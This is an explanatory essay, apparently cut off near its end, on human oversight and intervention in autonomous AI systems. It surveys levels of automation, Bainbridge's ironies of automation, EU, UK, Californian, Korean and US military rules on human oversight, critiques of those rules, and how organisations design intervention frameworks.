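# Human Intervention in Autonomous AI Systems: Rules, Operators and Workplace Culture

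## What it means for a human to intervene in an autonomous system

A person intervenes in an autonomous system by stopping, correcting, overriding or redirecting it, or by answering its request for help. For example, a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's computer, can pause before deleting a folder, show the command it is about to run, and wait for the user to approve or reject it. Anthropic calls this Manual mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, though recent versions start terminal sessions in another mode, where a second AI model reviews the commands in the user's place.

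*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) uses "autonomous" for systems that perform tasks with limited or no human help. This definition covers autopilots and chemical plant control computers as well as AI models. People intervene in all of these systems, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report or a plant operator switches a process to manual control. Cases differ in whose job it is to step in and how much that person can do in practice.

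### Seeing and acting

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening when there is reason to. The person assigned this work is the overseer, whatever their job title. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that oversight does not arise by accident, so an organisation has to name overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Interventions can take anywhere from a keystroke to several months, and the paper's list includes correcting one output, halting a process, escalation (passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise) and retraining the system.

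A person who intervenes in an autonomous system exercises control over it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition taken from the literature on company boards. Control in this sense does not require operating the system by hand. Calvert traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate over autonomous weapons, where philosophers attached two conditions to it. First, some person must be able to exert control over the system and bear moral responsibility for what it does. Second, the system's behaviour must follow human reasons and intentions. A designer who fixes a limit months in advance can meet the first condition, at least in part.

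Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight differently. For them, control happens before or during operation and prevents failures, while oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. They would call a user stopping an agent halfway through a command control, while Gaube and colleagues, who follow earlier research in using the term more broadly, would call it oversight. Much of this disagreement is about labels, but the narrower usage is helpful because it makes clear that noticing a failure doesn't stop it, and that oversight needs control to prevent harm.

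A person may be able to watch a system without being able to stop it, or be able to stop it without understanding what it is doing. A hospital safety officer, for example, might see a diagnostic tool getting worse every month but have no authority to switch it off. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of AI-written code changes in complex systems is not meaningful, because even the developers of such systems often cannot tell what a change will do. That seems too sweeping for a command that deletes a named folder, since anyone can see on the screen what it will do. But it is probably right for a long edit to an old payment system, where the user can reject the change but has little basis for deciding whether to.

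*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and fitting intentions for the role. The last two are easy to forget, and redesigning the stop button won't supply them. An overseer too tired to stick to a decision presumably lacks self-control, and one who mainly wants an empty queue lacks fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility for oversight without the means to carry it out.

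### Before, during and after

People can act on a system before, during or after its operation, a division Manheim and Homewood take from work on autonomous weapons. People make design decisions before operation and operational decisions during it, and afterwards they review what the system did, even if it is still running. Control before operation includes aviation rules that set the altitude, speed and weather in which an automatic flight guidance system may run, and the dose ranges in a hospital infusion pump. A bank acts afterwards when it reverses a fraudulent transfer.

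When a human can usefully intervene depends largely on how fast the system acts and whether its actions can be undone. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers have to set its limits in advance. A bank can intervene after a transfer because it can reverse the transfer at a tolerable cost. Nobody can restore a deleted folder that has no backup, so a coding agent might sensibly ask before deleting one but not before reading a file.

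People can intervene in a running system under two main arrangements. Under prior approval, the system waits for a person's consent before each action of a given kind. Under supervision by exception, the system acts by default, and a person steps in when prompted by an alarm, a request or their own monitoring. Manual mode in Claude Code uses prior approval. A driverless car that calls a remote assistant, who advises it without steering or braking, uses supervision by exception.

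Calvert reports three similar policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the system to an operational box beforehand. "Denied autonomy" leaves every critical event to a human. Under "supervised autonomy", people monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when required. This is a demanding kind of supervision by exception, because nobody may simply wait for an alarm. Real products mix these arrangements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the reviewing model lets most actions through, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

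The popular phrases for these arrangements are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The first corresponds roughly to prior approval, where the process cannot finish without the person's step, and the second to supervision by exception. The phrases fit these categories only loosely. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. The same line can be described as an automated system with a separate overseer or as one larger system with a human in the loop. They also point out that some people in the loop are there only to satisfy a formal requirement, in a system that was not designed to act on their judgment. Both phrases describe a person's position without specifying whether that person can observe the process or stop it.

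### Levels of automation

The idea that human involvement comes in degrees goes back to underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines were out of reach at the time, so they looked at what lay between those and manual control. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, their scale was meant to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or it is not. The original table filled three pages. Most people know it in a condensed form, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint and criticise:

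| Level | Division of work between computer and person |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
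| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it so decides |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 5 requires a person's approval before the system acts, while at level 6 the system goes ahead unless the person objects. Above that, the person gets less and less information. By level 9, a supervisor may have full authority to stop the machine but no way of knowing that it needs to be stopped.

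Johnson and colleagues think the scale has done some harm, and several of their complaints bear directly on intervention. The original title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied them to whole systems. A coding agent in Manual mode, for example, reads files freely but asks before it runs most shell commands, so no single level describes it. A higher level also does not always give the machine more power. A level 3 program that filters the options may influence the outcome more than a program that acts and reports, if the person has no other way to learn what was left out. Another complaint is that the fuller description of level 6 has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying list of functions, which includes requesting, approving and telling, has no function for stopping. Sheridan himself later remarked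 that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

In their 1978 report, Sheridan and Verplank predicted that as computer control grew more sophisticated, it would replace some human functions and put heavier demands on others. That prediction has held up better than their scale.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Five years later, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this is so. The paper mainly covers process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

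The argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do the job may be no more skilled than a novice. If the readings swing after such a person takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy.

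Knowledge also fades, and someone who only monitors a process never builds up short-term knowledge of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has no time for this and must act on minimal information.

When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong. The situation calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has removed the routine work that gave operators practice, while leaving them the hardest cases. Escalating to a supervisor does not solve the problem, because the supervisor is out of practice too.

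People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be added, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that is used because it decides better and faster than a person. The operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

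The paper's remedies are practical. Operators should take hands-on control for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is out of the question. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of compensating for a problem until it is beyond control, and shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training.

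Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies and some knowledge of industrial plants, and it does not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. Some parts of it apply to AI better than others. A programmer who supervises a coding agent may still write code on other days, and the fine motor timing that worried Bainbridge hardly matters at a keyboard. The difficulty of checking a machine that is better than its checker does apply to AI, and it increases as the models improve. Bainbridge also conceded that frequent alarms would keep an operator in practice, so the argument applies most strongly when operators step in only for exceptions and those exceptions are rare.

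### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Two further terms describe how an overseer's judgment can fail even when they have the information and power to intervene. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output when it is wrong. Bainbridge did not use the term but made a similar observation, that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for users who click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

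Automation bias and approval fatigue can look the same from outside, because both lead an overseer to approve something they should have rejected, but they have different causes. Automation bias can affect an overseer's first decision of the day if the system has a good record. Approval fatigue needs repetition, and it can set in even when the overseer distrusts the system. The remedies may conflict. Fewer requests should relieve the fatigue, but an overseer who gets few reports from a system, most of them good news, may come to trust it too much.

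More intervention is not always better. Gaube and colleagues observe that overseers can add their own errors and biases, and their most demanding standard for oversight requires people to correct wrong outputs while leaving right ones alone. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator made all the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

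Operators sometimes intervene when their employer does not want them to. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. It is unclear from the anecdote whether the operators were protecting their skills, protecting the plant or just relieving boredom, but the plant evidently had no shared understanding of when an operator should take over. Any organisation that runs an autonomous system faces three questions, whether or not it has a legal duty of oversight. What should its framework, the written rules for stepping in, specify about when a person may or must act, and with what power? Who should do the work, and how do they acquire and keep the skill? What makes a workplace accept a stopped machine as normal?

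## What laws require of human intervention

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law requiring human oversight of some AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and water supply, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, which builds the system, must make oversight possible, and the deployer, which uses it, must supply the people to carry it out.

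### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In every case, the overseer must be able to do five things, illustrated here with a program that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk because it is used in recruitment.

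*Understanding limits.* The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter might need to know that the provider tested the program only on English-language CVs, and to have a display that shows when the rejection rate jumps. Providers can pass on only the limits they know about, which is a serious problem with large AI models.

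*Staying aware of automation bias.* Article 14 requires the system to be provided in a form that lets overseers remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output. Because it requires only awareness, a provider could plausibly comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, whether or not that changes what recruiters do. Article 14 does not mention approval fatigue.

*Interpreting the output.* The recruiter needs to know whether a score of 72 is a probability, a percentile, or a number with no meaning outside the program.

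In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter must therefore be able to interview a candidate the system ranked last. An employer could still discourage this, for example by demanding a written justification each time, and the provider can do little to prevent that through the system's design.

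*Stopping.* The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". Specifying a safe state matters most for physical systems. Freezing every valve in a water network may be more dangerous than letting the controller run, so the provider has to work out in advance what a safe halt would be. The stop button is less useful for the ranking program, because it doesn't help applicants the employer has already rejected.

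All five items apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also sets no reaction time, no minimum catch rate (the share of harmful or wrong outputs that an overseer stops) and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Article 14 covers two of them, causal power and access to the facts, fairly thoroughly. It touches on self-control through the item on automation bias and leaves out the overseer's intentions.

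Under the article's second paragraph, oversight is meant to reduce risks, "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Overseers therefore get the risks that engineering has failed to remove, much as Bainbridge's plant operators got the leftover tasks.

The Act has one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Prior approval by a minimum number of people is much easier to audit than a duty to understand a system's limitations. But the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. That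 exception could exempt many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists a draft European standard on human oversight that was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The draft is meant mainly for providers and is not specific to any sector. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management. There is not yet an agreed way to measure whether people can oversee a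 system "effectively".

### What the deployer must supply

The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is the important addition. A recruiter arguably lacks it if a manager reverses every override, even if the software has an override button.

The article sets no qualification, licence, number of training hours or staffing level. It also lets the deployer decide how to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider specified. A small firm and a national tax office can therefore comply in very different ways. This flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both exam marking and power grids, but inspectors must judge case by case what counts as "necessary". Driverless cars and aircraft fall under their own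 safety laws, which often regulate operators much more closely.

Article 14 gives the overseer powers without specifying when to use them. Article 26 comes closest to creating a duty to intervene, but it places that duty on the deployer, the organisation using the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The overseer will often be the first to see the warning signs, but the article does not set out a procedure for reporting them to someone who can order the suspension.

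Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An investigator could use these logs to reconstruct what the system did before an overseer stepped in or failed to. The logs may also show how long the overseer looked at a case, depending on what the provider chose to record.

Article 26 adds an outside check on police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts tied to the offence.

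### The new timetable and the weaker literacy duty

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' main reasons were late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

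Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system lawfully placed on the EU market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. AI products rarely stay the same for long, so how long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change.

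The Omnibus also lets the Commission make exceptions for products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including those on human oversight. The Omnibus removes machinery from the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

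Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including coding agents and office chatbots that are not high-risk. The original version required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the new wording, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

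This matters less for high-risk systems, because the Omnibus did not change Article 26, and the people overseeing those systems will still need the necessary competence and training. For other systems, Article 4 is the Act's only general training duty, and a company could probably now meet it by offering a modest course without requiring anyone to pass.

### Adding a person does not change the risk class

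Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by promising that a human will make the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A program intended to rank job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. The draft treats human oversight as a duty the provider has because the system is high-risk.

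Human involvement plays a small role in one exemption. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, or improves work that a person has already completed. How people use the system may help to prove this. A program that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished notes could qualify. Adding a requirement for human review is not enough on its own, and no system that profiles people can qualify for the exemption.

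Under the draft, the European Commission would also assess the linked components of an AI agent as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if some would be exempt on their own. A company couldn't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by splitting an applicant-ranking system into a summariser, a scorer and a scheduler.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, presumably including oversight, are still to come.

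### Laws that stop applying when a person decides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

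Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the affected person requests human intervention, usually after the decision has been made. If a rejected borrower asks, for example, someone at the bank must review the decision. Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must be able to do. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities added that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

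The word "solely" creates a loophole in Article 22. If a loan officer takes part in the decision, the article may not apply, so a bank has a reason to involve an officer even if the officer does nothing useful. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. It held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a nominal human at the bank does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

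*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. People subject to a significant automated decision must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result, and tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

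The UK rules cover a decision if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as quoted in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). This wording improves on "solely" because rubber-stamping a decision plainly does not count as meaningful involvement. The statute leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though it requires considering how far the decision rests on profiling. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has long looked at whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it.

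The ICO's consultation on new draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that accompanies the guidance refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is unsurprising, because each organisation judges for itself whether its reviewers' involvement is meaningful, and gains from deciding that it is.

California's privacy regulator has more concrete rules on automated decision-making technology. They cover significant decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, and businesses that already use the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know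 how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

These conditions resemble a shorter version of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but they have the opposite legal effect. An EU provider must enable competent oversight because its system is high-risk, while a Californian business that has competent reviewers falls outside the rules and owes consumers neither the special notice nor the chance to opt out. The Californian definition's clear strength is that it requires the reviewer to analyse the case. This is hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know what the reviewer did with each file, and a list of approvals can look the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or two seconds.

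### South Korea and the US military

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU model. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending must arrange human management and supervision of the system, as well as risk management, explanations and user protection. The Act itself does not list powers as Article 14 does, or set a required level of competence. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so there is little evidence yet of what the duty requires in practice.

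The EU's AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it permits such weapons under conditions. It therefore does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often assume it does. The required judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon.

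Under those conditions, the weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must have an interface they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again, after realistic testing, before fielding.

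| Rule | When a person comes in | What the person must be able to do | Who it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use | Monitor, interpret, override, stop | Someone with competence, training, authority and support |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Usually afterwards, at the affected person's request | Not stated in the article | Someone acting for the organisation that decides |
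| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | During the decision, or afterwards on request | Take a "meaningful" part | Not stated |
| California's automated-decision rules | Before the decision is final | Analyse the output and change the decision | Someone who can interpret the output |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not stated | "Manage and supervise" | Not stated |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Before activation, and during use where the design allows | Judge the use of force; activate and deactivate functions | Trained commanders and operators |

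### Whether people can do what the rules demand

Every rule in the table rests on the assumption that a suitable person with the right powers will improve the outcome. Ben Green disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Others emphasize that officials keep discretion over the final decision. A third group requires oversight to be meaningful, for example by requiring that officials understand the algorithm and can overrule it.

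Green argues first that people cannot reliably do what the oversight policies ask of them. Experiments suggest that people often defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart, even when they get an explanation. Green also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because they treat oversight as a remedy. An agency or vendor that faces criticism of its algorithm can reply that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on a front-line official who had little power over the system.

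One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and relied on judges to use their discretion, but it did not require evidence that the warnings improve how judges use the score.

Many experiments support the first step, although the size of the problem varies by task. The second is harder to establish. Green examined policy texts and other researchers' experiments, but did not compare agencies that had oversight rules with similar agencies that didn't. A promise of human review may plausibly help a doubtful tool win approval, but the survey does not measure how often this happens.

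The criticism is strongest against the GDPR, the UK rules and California's, because under them a human reviewer's involvement can remove other protections. It is weaker against the AI Act, at least on the Commission's draft reading, because all the other duties for a high-risk system still apply however many people oversee it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 relies on oversight to reduce risk without evidence that it works. That is too strong as a general claim about oversight, but Article 14 does not explicitly require a provider to test whether overseers catch errors.

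Green proposes shifting the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For example, if trials showed that caseworkers missed most of a benefit tool's mistakes, the agency could not cite those caseworkers as a safeguard.

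This would be slow, and many local authorities have nobody who could run such a trial. It also suits public bodies much better than private firms, which do not usually let the public vote on their software. But approval in advance is still realistic. Directive 3000.09 already requires it for many autonomous weapons, though the reviewers are senior defence officials and the public has no say.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also accepts that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. But Laux wants institutions to compensate for their failings, as democracies do for the failings of officials. The proposals include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their terms, having them decide in groups, and letting others review and challenge what they do. Laux also argues that oversight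 that forms part of a decision, such as a judge reading a risk score before sentencing, needs different safeguards from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards.

The AI Act's two-person check is a small example of this approach because it guards against one checker failing. But extra checkers cost money and help only if their mistakes are reasonably independent. Two tired officers who trust the same face-matching system may well approve the same false match. Group decisions and fixed terms suit a benefits office better than a control room, where someone has to act within seconds.

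The AI Act can also be defended on the ground that it separates the duty to design for oversight (Article 14) from the duty to have someone present (Article 26). Green's criticism is most damaging to rules that only place a person beside a finished product. Article 14 applies earlier, when the provider can still change the product, and some of its requirements are useful even if overseers are mediocre. Even then, a system is better if it halts safely, keeps its outputs reversible and makes its scores intelligible.

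That defence works well for the stop function and the override, which an engineer can test without knowing much about the person who will use them. It works less well for understanding, interpretation and automation bias, because those depend on how people behave when they use the product. A provider could test that too, by planting known errors in a trial and counting how many the overseers catch. The word "effectively" in Article 14 would support requiring such a test, and the European standard on human oversight would be an obvious place for the requirement.

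## What an organisation's intervention framework contains

Most laws on human oversight leave the organisation to work out who steps in, when and how. An intervention framework sets this out in writing. A complete one covers the triggers for intervention, the actions a person may take, named roles and their authority, escalation routes, response times, staffing, logs, and tests of whether the arrangement works.

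Suppose a wholesaler uses AI agents to read suppliers' invoices, correct records, update bank details and make payments. The company's only written rule is that staff should monitor the agents and act on any concerns. At five o'clock on a Friday, a clerk notices that an agent is about to pay a regular supplier through a new bank account, which is a common sign of fraud. The rule is too vague for the clerk to know whether to block the payment, ring the supplier or email a manager who has gone home.

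A better rule would hold any payment to a bank account that is less than 30 days old. The duty clerk would ring the supplier using a number already on file, and could release or cancel the payment without asking anyone. If the clerk couldn't settle the matter within two hours, it would go to the finance manager, and the payment would stay on hold until the manager decided. In three sentences, this rule sets out a trigger, permitted actions, a named role, a deadline, an escalation route and a safe default.

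The main permitted actions are pausing, overriding, rolling back and shutting down. Pausing an agent causes little disruption if it can resume where it stopped. An override replaces a single output, such as a wrong amount. A rollback undoes what the agent has done, so it works only if someone kept the earlier records and nobody outside has acted on the new ones. A shutdown stops everything, and the company then needs another way to pay its bills. It makes sense to let many people pause the agents and fewer people restart them, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a premature restart. Some industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt, without penalty, an operation they believe is unsafe.

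### Separating a task from its oversight

Gaube and colleagues developed a general two-layer scheme for designing these arrangements at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the organisation's rules for the job. The oversight layer contains the work of reducing the system's risks, any tools that support this work, the overseers, and the rules they follow.

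The main example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. In the task layer, radiologists make diagnoses using the program's highlighted regions and probability scores. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits those diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the program's performance over time. One person can have a role in both layers, as when a radiologist corrects the program while making a diagnosis. Describing the layers separately is useful because the two jobs compete for the same working hours, so a hospital needs to schedule time for checking the program as well as for reading scans.

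Oversight has at least three levels. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs before they do harm, for example by correcting one patient's report. Systemic overseers look at many cases together and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties, and in a hospital they might order retraining after reading patient reports. An organisation needs more than real-time oversight because some faults can't be seen in any single case. If a hiring program takes three points off the score of every applicant with a certain accent, each score may look normal on its own.

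Overseers at every level monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and intervene. For example, a radiologist notices that the program has missed a bleed, judges that this endangers the patient, decides to override the program, and changes the report. This cycle is slower at the systemic level. A safety officer notices a pattern of missed bleeds and considers its clinical effects. A committee then restricts the program to certain patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the others and informs the vendor. The overseers then keep monitoring to see whether the intervention worked.

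The cycle also helps an organisation find out why an intervention failed. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires the right information to be available and overseers to notice it and interpret it correctly. Successful intervention requires a feasible action and overseers with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. If the wholesaler's clerks see changes to bank details a day late, the problem is the availability of information, which better training will not fix.

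### What a form revealed about hiring

Gaube and colleagues turned their scheme into a template that an organisation fills in for each layer and level. It has fields for the overseers' authority, decision thresholds, reporting routes, monitoring frequency and documentation. It also has fields that people might easily forget, such as how the monitoring tools could fail and what risks the oversight itself creates.

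Small teams of the paper's authors filled in the form for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring example, a program trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The program first transcribes the applicant's answers. Poor sound causes transcription errors that can lower the score, and the errors are worse if the applicant's first language is not English.

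Three people oversee the program. The hiring manager checks sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for changes in the scores of different groups and can stop the program. A compliance officer decides whether reported problems amount to unfairness and can also stop the program.

Filling in the form revealed that two formally designated overseers might each assume that the other would deal with a problem. The paper recommends clearer roles but doesn't identify the pair. The technician and the compliance officer seem most likely, because both can stop the program and each is supposed to warn the other. The completed form also leaves the decision to their training and discretion and sets no threshold at which either must act. One solution would be to have the technician stop the program whenever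 transcription errors for any group exceed a set limit, and have the compliance officer decide when to restart it.

The air traffic example has a similar weakness between controllers and their supervisors. It also shows that a standard list of interventions doesn't fit every job. Controllers may accept, change or override the AI's advice, check it with a pilot or colleague, disable a function, or escalate the problem to technical staff. They can't pause the traffic, because aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

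These trials suggest the template is good for exposing gaps in a plan. They don't show that organisations using it prevent more harm, since the authors filled in the forms themselves and did not compare results with and without them.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A framework can name an overseer who has no real chance of succeeding. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues define four conditions for effective oversight and argue that an overseer needs all of them.

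*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The power needed depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a university admissions program may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace that ignores the overseer. An unattractive option still counts, so a worker who can halt a production line has causal power even if halting it is expensive.

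*Epistemic access* means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Their knowledge can be imperfect as long as it is good enough to reduce the risk.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. The job itself can prevent this. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control in this sense.

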